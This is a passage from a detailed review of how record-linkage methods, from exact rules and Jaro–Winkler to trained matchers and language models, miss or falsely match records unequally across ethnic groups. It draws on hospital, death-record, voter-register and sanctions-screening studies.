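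Patients with addresses outside England had by far the worst results. In 2010–2015, more than half of their records had no NHS number, and the rules missed 31.6% of their true matches. Scoring reduced the share missed to 0.8%. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the researchers had no independent reference standard and built their own with a similar scoring method and many of the same fields.

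The mother-and-baby linkage didn't use names either. Harron and colleagues report that linkage errors were more common among babies who weren't white, but in their counts both kinds of error were less common for Asian babies than for white babies. The software failed to link 0.27% of Asian babies, 0.33% of white babies, 0.51% of Black babies and 0.82% of babies in the Other group. False matches made up 0.7% of accepted links for both Asian and Black babies, 0.8% for white babies and 1.7% for the Other group.

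Only the Other group's records were clearly matched less accurately than those of white babies. The difference in missed matches between Black and white babies is small enough to be due to chance, even with nearly 5,000 Black babies in the study. Missing data were a much stronger predictor of error. Length of pregnancy was missing from 12% of correctly linked records, 64% of false matches and 80% of missed matches.

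### Births, schools and censuses

Studies that compare linked with unlinked records cover far more people but give weaker evidence about errors. *Linkage of Maternity Hospital Episode Statistics data to birth registration* describes an attempt to link 6.7 million English births between 2005 and 2014 with the mothers' hospital records. About 3% of all births had no link, compared with over 5% of births of Black African babies. Geography may explain some of the gap, since many Black African families live in London, where the linkage rate was lower than in most other regions.

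*Linkage of maternity hospital episode statistics birth records to birth registration*, an overlapping study, found a different pattern among births in 2005 and 2006, which the researchers linked to the babies' own hospital records. Unlinked babies were slightly more likely to be white. The researchers found no link for 8.1% of Black African babies, 5.7% of Bangladeshi babies and 8.3% of babies overall. A group can therefore have a higher unlinked share than average in one linkage and a lower one in another, even in the same country and period.

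England's linkage of school and hospital records used first names, surnames, dates of birth and postcodes. *Linking education and hospital data in England* reports that pupils from ethnic minorities were less likely to be linked than white pupils, particularly at the first step of each algorithm. ADR UK's summary of the research, which has the same title, calls the differences relatively small. It suggests that schools or hospitals may have recorded unfamiliar names badly, or that disadvantaged families may have moved more often. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because a misspelled name and an old postcode both leave a pupil unlinked.

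Studies in other countries have found larger gaps, but not all of the missing links are errors. *Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends* describes a Swiss project that linked deaths between 2001 and 2007 to the 2000 census. The project found no census record for 12.2% of foreigners who died, compared with 4.7% of Swiss citizens. Some of the foreigners may have had no record because they arrived after the census.

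In Brazil, researchers linked birth records to a cohort of about 100 million people. The share of birth records they linked rose from 39.4% to 80.2% between 2001 and 2015, according to *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research*. People with linked records were more likely to be white, but they were also better educated, had better living conditions and were more likely to live in cities. Some of the other births may never have been registered.

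### American death records

American researchers often search the National Death Index, a government file of death records, to find out whether survey participants have died. The searches work better when researchers know the participant's Social Security number, which *Early mortality experience in a large military cohort* describes as the most important factor. The paper cites studies in which the index identified between 87.0% and 97.9% of deaths.

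Miller, McCarty and Parker (2017), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in a Linkage with the National Death Index*, estimated how many links to death records were missed because survey participants had no Social Security number on file. They used data on National Health Interview Survey participants from 1989 to 2009 and deaths up to 2011. Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander participants were less likely than white participants to have a number on file. The researchers compared recorded death rates for people with and without a number, adjusting for age, sex, self-reported health, education and whether they were born in the United States. They concluded that the search had missed more than 18% of expected links for Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander participants, and about 10% for white participants.

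These percentages are estimates that assume participants without a number died at the same rate as otherwise similar participants with one. If people who withheld their number were healthier in ways the survey didn't measure, the true share of missed links would be lower.

A follow-up of children treated for a kidney cancer shows a similar pattern, though it involved few deaths. *Mortality ascertainment of participants in the National Wilms Tumor Study* reports that a search of the index found 6 of about 12 expected deaths among patients with a Social Security number on file, but only 12 of about 67 among those without. The study had also lost touch with 26% of Hispanic participants within ten years, compared with 9.5% of non-Hispanic white participants, so it relied more on the index to establish whether Hispanic participants were alive.

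Missing Social Security numbers account for the gap that Miller and colleagues measured, but names probably make it worse. Without the number, a link depends mainly on name and date of birth, so its absence reduces link quality more for people whose names vary between records. In *Differential record linkage by Hispanic ethnicity and age in linked mortality studies*, Lariscy (2011) found that links to death records were of lower quality for Hispanic adults than for non-Hispanic white adults, and for foreign-born adults than for those born in the United States. This pattern would be expected if both names and missing numbers mattered, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

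### Checking human reviewers against fingerprints

Texas courts and prisons record a person's name and date of birth again for each new case or sentence, and link the records by fingerprint. *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2021) uses those links as the ground truth. Its data cover about 2 million people in the courts of Harris County, which includes Houston, and in the state's prisons. The researchers removed exact duplicates, so the software had to match only records that differed in name or date of birth. This makes the software's error rates look high compared with those in the hospital studies.

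The researchers also asked assistants to review 5,000 pairs of records by hand. Three assistants judged each pair separately, and the majority decided. The assistants saw each person's name, date of birth and race, and some details of the case or prison stay. The researchers told them to accept a match only when they were confident.

The researchers then trained one matching model on the assistants' decisions and another on the fingerprint results for the same 5,000 pairs. They compared both models with a simple rule that required five of six parts of the name and date of birth to agree exactly, and with a larger model trained on a million fingerprint-checked pairs. The larger model could also use race and sex. The table shows the share of true matches that each method missed.

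| Group | Exact rule | 5,000 pairs, reviewers' decisions | 5,000 pairs, fingerprints | 1 million pairs, fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| Black | 20% | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 26% | 12% | 7% |
| Men | 21% | 23% | 17% | 10% |
| Women | 32% | 24% | 14% | 12% |

The model trained on the reviewers' decisions missed 26% of true matches for Hispanic people and 19% for white people. Training on fingerprints instead reduced the gap to 1 percentage point. Both models used the same records and the same number of training pairs, so the difference came from the reviewers' judgements. Gross and Mueller-Smith conclude that reviewers were too cautious about accepting matches, especially for Hispanic people and women. When they examined the mistakes, they found that the reviewers had relied too much on similar names and too little on similar dates of birth.

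This study connects an ethnic gap to names more directly than the others covered here. A reviewer who sees Garcia Marquez on one record and Marquez on another may reject a true match even though the dates of birth agree. The same error can occur when a woman changes her surname after marrying. Relying on names can also cause false matches when two people have similar names but different dates of birth.

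When the 5,000-pair models replaced the reviewers' decisions, the share of accepted links that were false rose from 2% to 5% for Hispanic people and from 5% to 17% for women. With the larger model, the share for women was 10%.

The size of the reviewers' effect is also uncertain. The reviewers found 92% of the true matches in their sample, and 4% of the matches they accepted were false. The 5,000 pairs contained only about 170 true matches, far too few to measure the reviewers' accuracy for each group. Models trained on fewer than 50,000 pairs varied considerably with the pairs chosen, so another sample might have produced a larger or smaller gap. Some of the reviewers' caution came from their instructions. People who have been arrested may also give false names more often than hospital patients. The study gives no separate figures for Asian people.

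Many studies use reviewers' decisions as the reference standard, so reviewers' mistakes affect the measured error rates. If a reviewer and the software both reject the same true match, the study counts the software's decision as correct and understates missed matches. The understatement is greatest for people whose names reviewers find hardest to judge.

### Indiana's patient records

Barboi tested a version of the Fellegi–Sunter model on four sets of paired patient records from Indiana. The pairs came from a statewide health exchange, a newborn screening programme, the exchange's links to Social Security death records, and its links to a county health department. The model used names, addresses, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers and other details. Two reviewers judged whether each of 62,000 pairs matched, and a third settled the 3.9% on which they disagreed. Barboi acknowledges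 that reviewers may be less reliable when names or naming customs are unfamiliar.

Only the health exchange and the newborn programme recorded race and ethnicity. Across racial groups in these two sources, the software missed 1% to 15% of true matches according to the study's abstract, but up to 42% according to its results section. For Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, it missed about 1% to 15%.

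The type of record mattered at least as much as the patient's race. Asian, Black and white patients all had more missed matches and more false matches in the newborn records than in the health exchange. Within the newborn records, error rates were fairly similar across groups. Variation was largest among record pairs with missing or conflicting details, so Barboi attributes much of the inequality to data quality.

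The study's design makes ethnic gaps hard to measure. The researchers assigned a pair to a group only if both records gave the same race or ethnicity, which excluded many of the lowest-quality records. In the health exchange, ethnicity was missing from 84% of records and race from 62%. Only 275 of the exchange's 15,000 pairs were classed as Hispanic and 30 as Native American, and not all of those were true matches. The researchers also ran the software separately for each group, so it could set weights to suit that group's records. A hospital that uses the same weights for every patient might see larger gaps. The researchers didn't measure the effect of names separately from that of other details, which requires an experiment with simulated errors.

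### What linkage errors do to research findings

Linkage errors can distort a study's results even when they affect every group equally. Many studies use a link as the outcome. For example, researchers may count people as having reoffended if the software links them to a prison record. Suppose a programme cuts reoffending from 40% to 20%. If the software misses a quarter of the true matches in each group, the rates appear to be 30% and 15%, and the fall appears to be 15 percentage points instead of 20.

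Unequal error rates can make groups appear to differ when they don't. If two groups both reoffend at a rate of 40%, but the software misses 10% of one group's matches and 25% of the other's, their rates will appear to be 36% and 30%.

Missed matches can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a training scheme raises wages by $2,000 for people who are easy to match and does nothing for an equal number who are hard to match. The true average gain is $1,000. If the software links everyone in the first group but only half of the second, a study of only the linked people will show an average gain of $1,333. In simulations, Gross and Mueller-Smith found that missed matches shrank the estimated effect when the outcome was whether a person was linked to a record, but inflated it when the study left out unlinked people and those people benefited least.

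Studies of English hospital records have measured the size of such distortions. In children's intensive care, missed matches reduced the measured share of admissions that were readmissions from 53.2% to 51.2%. In the wider hospital database, according to Hagger-Johnson and colleagues, the odds that a Black patient would return within a year were 0.78 times those for a white patient, but 0.81 times under the exact rules. For Asian patients, both figures were 0.98. The distortion was much greater for people with no fixed address. Their odds of returning were 0.58 times those of patients from less deprived areas, but 0.40 times under the rules, which made them appear to need less hospital care than they did.

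If a search of American death records misses 18% of deaths in one group and 10% in another, the ratio of the first group's death rate to the second's will appear about 9% lower than it is. A true ratio of 0.80 would appear as 0.73. That could matter for Hispanic Americans, whose recorded death rates are surprisingly low given their average incomes. The gap in missed links was large, but when Miller and colleagues corrected for the missing links, the differences in mortality between ethnic groups changed only modestly.

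Black Americans have higher death rates than white Americans for most of their lives, but lower rates after about age 85. Missed deaths among the oldest Black adults could produce this pattern, known as a crossover. Lariscy (2017) found that links to death records were less reliable for Black adults, but that this did not explain the crossover.

Researchers who can't see the names can still test how far their results depend on the linkage, for example by repeating the analysis with only the strongest links. Harron and colleagues did this by raising the threshold for their mother-and-baby records from 20 to 45. If the result changes, linkage errors may be responsible, though a stricter threshold also leaves out more of the people who are hardest to link.

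Petrović-van der Deen, Gibb and colleagues (2024) compared disease rates in New Zealand's linked government records, using different sources of ethnicity data and ways of choosing the population. The lung cancer rate among Māori ranged from 2.88 to 3.21 times the European rate, and the cardiovascular disease rate from 1.70 to 1.87 times. Losing people during linkage and changing the source of ethnicity data each affected the size of the gap, but Māori had much higher rates of both diseases whichever records the researchers used.

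## An experiment that separates name structure from poor record-keeping

Real records rarely show why software misses more of one group's matches. Clerks may make more mistakes with that group's names, which Lam and colleagues call unequal exposure to error. Or the mistakes may be of a kind that the software handles badly, such as a dropped surname instead of a mistyped letter. The first problem calls for better data entry, and the second for better software. In an experiment reported in January 2026, the researchers tried to separate the two by adding errors to voter records and counting how many of the altered records the software could still match to the originals.

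### Adding the errors

They started with 848,566 records from North Carolina's voter register for October 2022. To make the errors realistic, they used the discrepancies in voters' names between successive annual copies of the register. They noted how many letters each discrepancy changed, whether it inserted, deleted or replaced them, and where in the name it fell. Their program then chose a name to alter, drew one of these profiles and changed the name to fit it. It did this in three settings:

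- **Uniform errors:** the program altered 10% of forenames and 10% of surnames at random, using profiles from all voters combined.
- **Group-specific errors:** every ethnic group had the same error rate, but the profiles came from that group's own discrepancies.
- **Unequal errors:** the profiles were again group-specific, but minority groups had higher error rates than white voters.

The researchers made five altered files for each setting and used Splink to link a 5% sample of each back to the originals. Splink compared only records with the same birth year, gender and first three letters of the forename. The tested methods differed only in how they compared names.

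For each method and setting, the researchers chose the threshold that brought the overall missed match rate closest to 20%. That rate is high compared with the exact rules for English hospital records, which missed only 4.1% of children's readmissions.

### Equal and unequal error rates

The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each group's missed match rate was than that of non-Hispanic white voters. The method was Jaro–Winkler with term-frequency adjustment, which gives more weight to agreement on rare names.

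| Ethnic group | Uniform errors | Group-specific errors | Unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black | +0.1 | −1.1 | +8.6 |
| Asian | −1.3 | −2.5 | +30.8 |
| Hispanic | +5.2 | +4.8 | +36.3 |
| Mixed | +11.4 | +10.5 | +32.1 |
| Indigenous or Pacific Islander | +11.8 | +11.3 | +60.0 |

Giving each group its own forms of error changed the gaps by little more than a point, but giving the groups different error rates widened them greatly. Lam and colleagues conclude that unequal error rates cause much larger disparities than differences in the form of error.

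Even when every group had the same rate and mix of errors, the software's miss rate was over 11 percentage points higher for Mixed and Indigenous voters than for white voters. Differences in the names themselves probably caused these gaps. Indigenous voters, for example, have relatively few distinct names in the register. This effect is present with both uniform and group-specific errors, so comparing the two doesn't measure it.

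### What term-frequency adjustment changed

The next table gives the missed match rates under unequal errors. The name-feature model is a new method the researchers designed to reduce the gaps.

| Ethnic group | Jaro–Winkler, unadjusted | Jaro–Winkler, adjusted | Name-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 2.6% | 15.3% | 18.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 15.8% | 23.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 56.0% | 46.1% | 21.9% |
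| Hispanic | 63.1% | 51.5% | 28.3% |
| Indigenous or Pacific Islander | 77.8% | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| All voters | 10.8% | 20.3% | 19.0% |

Term-frequency adjustment appears to cut the gap for Hispanic voters from 60.4 points to 36.3, but more than half of that reduction came from the software missing more matches for white voters. The software also missed more matches for Black voters, but their gap narrowed from 13.1 points to 8.6 because the increase for white voters was larger.

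The comparison is unfair because the unadjusted method missed only 10.8% of matches overall, about half the target. It probably couldn't get closer, because without frequencies every pair with identical names gets the same score, so a threshold that rejects one such pair rejects them all. The results for uniform errors support this explanation. About 19% of those records had an error in at least one name, and the unadjusted method missed 19.1%, much as a rule requiring exact agreement would.

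Uniform errors also allowed a fairer test of the adjustment, because both methods then missed close to 20% of matches. The adjustment reduced the gap with white voters from 11.9 points to 5.2 for Hispanic voters, from 17.4 to 11.4 for Mixed voters, and only from 13.6 to 11.8 for Indigenous voters. Asian voters went from 4.4 points worse than white voters to 1.3 points better. The adjustment also reduced false matches from 1.87% to 0.98%.

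The 20% target also affects the adjusted results. Under unequal errors, the program altered only about 1% of white voters' names, but the adjusted method missed 15.3% of their matches, so most of the missed records had no added errors. Their names were probably so common that even exact agreement scored below the threshold. An organisation that used a lower threshold would find many of these matches, and its gaps between groups would be different.

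The tables in the paper by Lam and colleagues show that the gaps of 36.3 and 8.6 points are differences in missed match rates, although the abstract wrongly describes them as differences in false match rates. With the adjusted method, the false match rates for Hispanic and Black voters were each only 0.2 points higher than the rate for white voters.

### How the name-feature model works

Jaro–Winkler compares the letters in two forenames. The name-feature model compares 13 features of each forename, including length, ratio of vowels to consonants, whether it ends in a vowel, how rare it is and how many other names begin with the same three letters.

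Many of these features overlap, so the model uses principal components analysis to condense them into eight uncorrelated scores for each forename. The first mostly reflects the name's length, and the second mostly reflects its vowels and rarity.

The model compares two forenames by taking the difference between them on each of the eight scores. It sorts each difference into one of several bands, which are based on how much a voter's own forename typically differs when it varies between annual copies. Splink gives each band its own match weight, as it would for levels of spelling similarity. The model still compares surnames by Jaro–Winkler with term-frequency adjustment.

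This lets the software accept two spellings that differ in several letters but have a similar overall shape. It also makes different names easier to confuse. Marina and Marisa have the same length, the same vowels and the same first three letters, so the model can distinguish them by little except rarity.

Under unequal errors, the name-feature model had an overall false match rate of 4.28%, compared with 0.55% for adjusted Jaro–Winkler. The model's false match rate was 4.4 percentage points higher for Black voters than for white voters, 5.9 points higher for Asian voters, 14.7 for Hispanic voters and 35.2 for Indigenous voters. With adjusted Jaro–Winkler, the largest of these gaps was 1.9 points.

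Asian voters benefited most from the trade-off. Their missed match rate fell by 24 points, while their false match rate rose by much less. For Indigenous voters, missed matches fell by 41 points but false matches rose by at least 32, so the model largely replaced one kind of error with the other.

The false match rates could be higher still in a full register. The researchers' description suggests that they linked each 5% sample only to itself, which would give each record about one-twentieth as many possible wrong matches as in the full register. Lam and colleagues recommend using the model with further details, such as full date of birth, or sending ambiguous cases to clerical review.

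### How unequal the errors really are

The conclusion about exposure depends on how unequal the researchers made the exposure weights. They gave Black and Hispanic voters 0.2, Asian voters 0.15, and white and Indigenous voters 0.1. They call these weights illustrative and intended them as a stress test, not as estimates of real error rates.

The program used the weights to divide a fixed number of errors between the groups, whatever their size, so groups with the same weight could have very different error rates. White and Indigenous voters started with the same weight and, after some adjustments, received 8.7% and 7.4% of the errors, respectively. If white voters made up two-thirds of the file and Indigenous voters 1%, altering 10% of all names in these shares would affect 1.3% of white voters' names and 74% of Indigenous voters' names. Errors actually affected about 1% of white voters'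 names, compared with more than a third of Indigenous voters' forenames and two-thirds of their surnames.

The researchers could have estimated more realistic rates from the register, since it records each voter's ethnic group and they had already identified the discrepancies. They published the forms of discrepancy for each group but not how common discrepancies were in each.

Measured rates from Britain are much closer together. Lam (2024), in *Estimating identifier error rates in ALSPAC*, compared two sets of records for children in a long-running study of families around Bristol. The table shows how often the names in the two sets differed.

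| Ethnic group | Children | Forename differed | Surname differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,756 | 13.0% | 5.6% |
| Black | 125 | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| Asian | 105 | 13.3% | Under 5% |
| Other | 74 | 14.9% | 12.2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the forename differences were nicknames or short forms, such as Sam for Samuel. At these rates, if the two kinds of difference were independent, software that required exact names would miss 17.9% of white children's matches and 21.2% of Black children's. That 3.3-point gap is about a quarter of the 13.1 points that the unadjusted method produced for Black voters under unequal errors.

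The minority groups in the British figures are also small, and the difference in surname errors between Black and white children could be due to chance. Children in recently immigrated families may have more errors in their records than children in a regional birth study. But minority groups don't always have worse records. Asian patients had the fewest errors in the hospital data that Harron and colleagues studied, though that study left out names.

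The Bristol study also tested linkage with real errors and more information. Using names, sex, date of birth and the mother's surname, the software missed 346 of 13,281 matches, or 2.6%. Term-frequency adjustment reduced missed matches to 319 and false matches from 15 to 6. Lam does not break these results down by ethnic group, so it is unclear whether the adjustment narrowed any gaps between groups.

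### A narrow test of the form of error

The experiment compared a very large difference in exposure to errors with a fairly small difference in the form of those errors. Most surname discrepancies were large in every group, so drawing surname errors from each group's own profile made little difference. Lam and colleagues, in earlier work on almost the same copies of the register, called the discrepancies name changes, not errors.

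The profiles also describe how letters were edited, but not why. They don't deliberately reproduce a swapped forename and surname or a change of romanisation system. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* describes a simulation that altered North Carolina voter records in one way at a time. Spelling comparisons coped well with misspellings, nicknames and dropped middle names, but failed when the first and last names were swapped. The simulation did not compare ethnic groups, but it shows that two files with the same error rate can differ greatly in how hard they are to link.

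The experiment also couldn't test how well any method handled errors in the first three letters of a forename, because blocking limited Splink to comparing records that shared those letters. Lam and colleagues listed a second blocking rule that also required the same surname, but it added no pairs because the first rule already covered them. They acknowledge that blocking favoured Jaro–Winkler, which relies heavily on the start of a name. With looser blocking, they expect the name-feature model's advantage in missed matches to grow, but they also expect it to produce more false matches.

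The experiment shows that software can miss far more of a group's matches when that group's names contain far more errors. It doesn't establish that exposure matters more than form in real databases. The confidence intervals, often less than half a point wide, don't settle this because they reflect how much the results varied across five sets of random errors, not uncertainty about the exposure weights.

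### Later evidence

In July 2026, Lam and colleagues published an abstract on what appears to be a larger version of the experiment, using 8.7 million records. They again report that term-frequency adjustment reduced ethnic gaps without removing them, and that the name-feature model reduced them most. They call the rise in false matches "modest" but give no figures. In the January results, the false-match rate rose nearly eightfold under unequal errors, and from 0.98% to 7.64% under uniform errors.

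Lam and colleagues also report in their abstract that white voters consistently had the lowest missed match rates. In January, however, the unadjusted method had a missed match rate 1.4 points lower for Black voters than for white voters when group-specific errors occurred at equal rates. The larger dataset may explain the change, but the abstract doesn't give the group results needed to check.

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest work is a Greek master's thesis on bias in entity matching, *Μελέτη της μεροληψίας σε αλγόριθμους αντιστοίχισης οντοτήτων* (Αβρονιδάκη, 2026), which used Splink to link 10,000 North Carolina voter records to altered copies. Splink missed 21% of matches for white voters, 38% for Black voters, 44% for Hispanic voters and 60% for Asian voters.

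These gaps are large, but the thesis is weak evidence of what caused them. Αβρονιδάκη did not vary the rate and form of error separately. She also used a program to guess each voter's ethnic group from the name, and Splink matched records on that guess along with forename and surname. If a spelling error changed the guess, Splink lowered the pair's score twice, once for the error and once for the apparent difference in ethnicity. The sample also included only 375 voters whom the program classed as Asian and 134 as Hispanic.

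## What trained models and language models change

The comparators described so far use formulas that people wrote. A trained matcher learns its rule from labelled pairs of records. A language model also uses what it learned about names from large amounts of text, so it can link Md to Mohammed, which counting shared letters can't do. Trained matchers and language models usually make fewer mistakes overall than older methods, but few tests have measured whether the remaining mistakes fall equally on different groups.

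### Learning from labelled pairs

A simple trained matcher turns each pair of records into similarity scores, x₁, x₂ and so on, for the forename, surname, date of birth and other fields. Logistic regression, a common method, converts them into a match probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

For each labelled pair, the software compares p with the right answer, 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match. It then adjusts b and the weights w to reduce the total error across all pairs. Neural matchers have far more weights and can take the text of the records directly as input, but they learn in a similar way.

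Training reduces the total error, so a small group has little influence on the weights. Suppose that among pairs with the same date of birth but dissimilar surnames, 60% of a minority's pairs are true matches, compared with 5% of everyone else's, and the minority accounts for one such pair in 20. Overall, 7.8% of these pairs are true matches. A matcher that uses only the similarity scores will give them all a probability of about 8% and reject them. Adding more of the minority's pairs to the training data would help, as would a score that separates the two cases, such as whether one surname contains the other.

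Many neural matchers start from a pretrained language model, which is then fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled pairs. According to Peeters, Steiner and Bizer, these matchers need many task-specific examples and perform poorly on unfamiliar records.

The labels can also be biased, as they were when reviewers in Texas rejected too many true matches for Hispanic people. In *Labeling Training Data for Entity Matching Using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) study using language models to label the pairs instead. This saves clerks' time, but a smaller matcher trained on those labels could repeat the language model's mistakes.

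In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) describe a fine-tuned matcher that checks users' identities at Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform. They first trained a small language model to split about 10,000 Indian names into first, middle and last names. They then trained it on 20,000 labelled pairs of names, which they expanded to more than 50,000 by reordering names and removing spaces.

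On 50,000 other pairs, the matcher was 99.02% accurate, compared with 57.4% for Levenshtein similarity. Judging by the published figures, about 80% of the test pairs were true matches, so accepting every pair would have been about 80% accurate. The matcher missed 1.1% of true matches, but Chourasia and colleagues give no results by region, language or community. If a group made up 2% of the true matches, and the matcher missed 30% of that group's matches and about 0.5% of everyone else's, it would still miss only 1.1% overall.

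The labels give some reason to check for unequal error rates. In the published examples, Subham and Shubham match because transliteration varies, while Vipin and Bipin don't match because they are different people. The second label may be right for that pair, but Bengali uses the same letter for b and v, so one man can easily be Vipin in one record and Bipin in another. A matcher that learned to reject such pairs would miss matches mainly for people from Bengal. Dream11 has stopped reviewing doubtful pairs by hand, so users whom the software wrongly rejects have to contact customer service.

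### Placing similar names close together

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a name. During training, the software adjusts the numbers so that known versions of the same name get similar lists and different names get dissimilar ones. It then usually compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. In an invented example, Xalxo is (0.8, 0.6), Khalkho is (0.6, 0.8) and Smith is (−0.6, 0.8), so Xalxo scores 0.96 against Khalkho and 0 against Smith. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Software can also find a name's nearest neighbours even when they start with different letters, which avoids a common problem with blocking.

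Some embeddings work across scripts. *Symphonym* (2026) represents place names from 36 writing systems by their sound. In a test on medieval Hebrew and Arabic place names, it ranked the correct match first 89.3% of the time. The test didn't include people's names.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested general-purpose embeddings on people's names. The study used 7,103 entries from the British and EU sanctions lists and, for each kind of name variation, 200 fictional bank customers who were meant to be people on those lists. It recorded how often the software found the right entry.

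| Name on the customer's record | Spelling comparison | With embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as listed | 100% | 100% |
| With typing errors | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Cyrillic name in Turkish romanisation | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Arabic-origin name in Turkish spelling | 69.0% | 74.0% |

The spelling comparison handled typing errors well but missed nearly a third of the Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Embeddings removed more than half of the shortfall for Cyrillic names but only about a sixth of it for Arabic-origin names. Across the whole test, embeddings found 22 more of the 1,200 listed people and raised the number of alerts from 5,823 to 7,383. Rules generated the variant spellings, so the rates for real customers may differ.

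### The 2023 fairness evaluation

In 2023, before most work on matching with large language models, Shahbazi and colleagues tested 13 matchers on eight datasets. One matcher used hand-written rules, seven were simple trained models and five were neural networks. Six of the datasets were standard collections of songs, publications, products and cricketers. They built the other two from records of people: the mock no-fly list mentioned earlier, and FacultyMatch, which covers computer scientists working in China or Germany.

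In FacultyMatch, the matchers had to link each scientist's name to a copy with random letters added, removed or replaced. They also received the country. All the names were in Latin letters, so the test didn't cover Chinese characters or competing romanisations. The table gives missed matches as a share of true matches, and false matches as a share of accepted links.

| Matcher | Missed, China | Missed, Germany | False, China | False, Germany |
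|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto (neural) | 41% | 15% | 23% | 6% |
| GNEM (neural) | 22% | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| MCAN (neural) | 60% | 30% | 14% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | 5% | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Random forest | 4% | 11% | 2% | 1% |

The five neural matchers missed a share of matches 1.9 to 2.7 times as large for scientists in China as for those in Germany. Shahbazi and colleagues report "44% to 75%" more missed matches, but those percentages compare the shares of matches found. Among the simple trained models with reported results, none missed more matches for China than for Germany, and most missed fewer.

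The researchers attribute the gaps to Chinese names being more alike in Latin letters. Ditto, for example, linked Qingming Huang to Qing-Hu Huang. But the design of the test may also have contributed. To enlarge the Chinese group's share of the data, the researchers removed 80% of the non-matching pairs that included someone in Germany, apparently from both the training and test data. This left far fewer German pairs that could be falsely matched. Restoring them would multiply the German group's false matches by about five and raise the share of Ditto's German matches that are false from 6% to about 24%, close to the figure for China. Training on so few German non-matches may also have made the matchers more likely to accept German pairs, and so less likely to miss true matches.

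Black people made up 52% of the mock no-fly list but only 20% of the passengers. The simple trained models made no mistakes. With all five neural matchers, a larger share of accepted links was false for Black people than for white people, for example 31% against 22% with Ditto and 19% against 5% with MCAN. Ditto matched a James Brown to a "Samanthai Browne". These percentages don't give an innocent passenger's risk of being stopped, which also depends on how many passengers the software flags.

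Shahbazi and colleagues compared 11 fairness measures. One, statistical parity, requires the software to accept the same share of pairs from every group, whether or not the matches are correct. The two that most often revealed unfairness were the share of true matches found and the share of accepted links that were correct. Results also depended on the threshold for accepting a match. On the song data, Ditto was fair to every group at a threshold of 0.6 but unfair to seven at 0.65.

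A later tool, *FairEM360* (2024), lets an organisation run this kind of audit on its own matcher, using five fairness measures. The tool still needs records for which the correct matches and each person's group are known.

### Asking a language model

To use a language model as a matcher, a program sends it a prompt containing instructions and the two records. The model can reply with a score or with a single word, "yes" or "no". It produces a number for each possible reply, z_yes and z_no, from which the program can calculate a match probability:

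p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The program then applies a threshold, as with any other matcher.

In a worked example from *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (2025), a model compares a bank applicant, Khalid Sheikh Al-Maktoum, with a sanctions entry for "Al Maktum, Khalid S." According to its explanation, Maktoum and Maktum are common transliterations, the name order is reversed, and Sheikh is an honorific that records may omit. The birth years also agree, so the model flags a possible match. A spelling formula would need a separate rule for each of those differences.

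The instructions given to a language model affect how it matches records. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) told models to look for contradictions, such as conflicting dates, and to accept a pair if they found none. Their benchmark contains 755,540 pairs of records for people, companies and other entities. OpenSanctions' analysts labelled some of the pairs, and its system derived the rest from the analysts' decisions. OpenSanctions' older matcher, a logistic regression with a deliberately low threshold, missed 0.6% of true matches, but 15.5% of the links it accepted were false. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, missed 0.9% of true matches, and 1.2% of the links it accepted were false.

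Smith and colleagues report that the language models' errors were concentrated in names written in different scripts and in records with minor discrepancies, such as dates one day apart, but they don't give error rates by script. Only 3.8% of the pairs had one record in Latin letters and the other in another script, so a model could do badly on these pairs and still have a very low overall error rate. For example, GPT-4o's missed matches made up about 0.7% of all pairs. If they had all been cross-script pairs, GPT-4o would have missed at least 18% of the true cross-script matches.

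*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* reports that its method linked names in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English versions more accurately overall than an existing tool that relies on commercial language models. The test combined names of people, organisations and places.

Huyut also asked three open language models to decide which sanctions alerts to clear under a bank's written policy. After Huyut excluded 21 faulty test records, the models wrongly cleared between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people whose alerts reached them. A simple rule based on dates of birth cleared none of them. One model, Gemma, made most of its errors by treating reordered or mistyped names as different names. Huyut doesn't break the errors down by name origin. The error rates also exclude listed people whom the first screen missed, many of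 whom had Arabic-origin names.

### The same people in another script

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) measured how script affects a language model's answers. They collected pairs of names for 601 people, such as a usual name and a birth name or alias, in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They asked five models, in English, whether the two names belonged to the same person, and included pairs of names from different people for comparison.

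| Model | Missed, Devanagari | Missed, Latin | False, Devanagari | False, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 72.3% | 31.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 32.2% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 17.3% | 12.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 2.7% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 58.5% |

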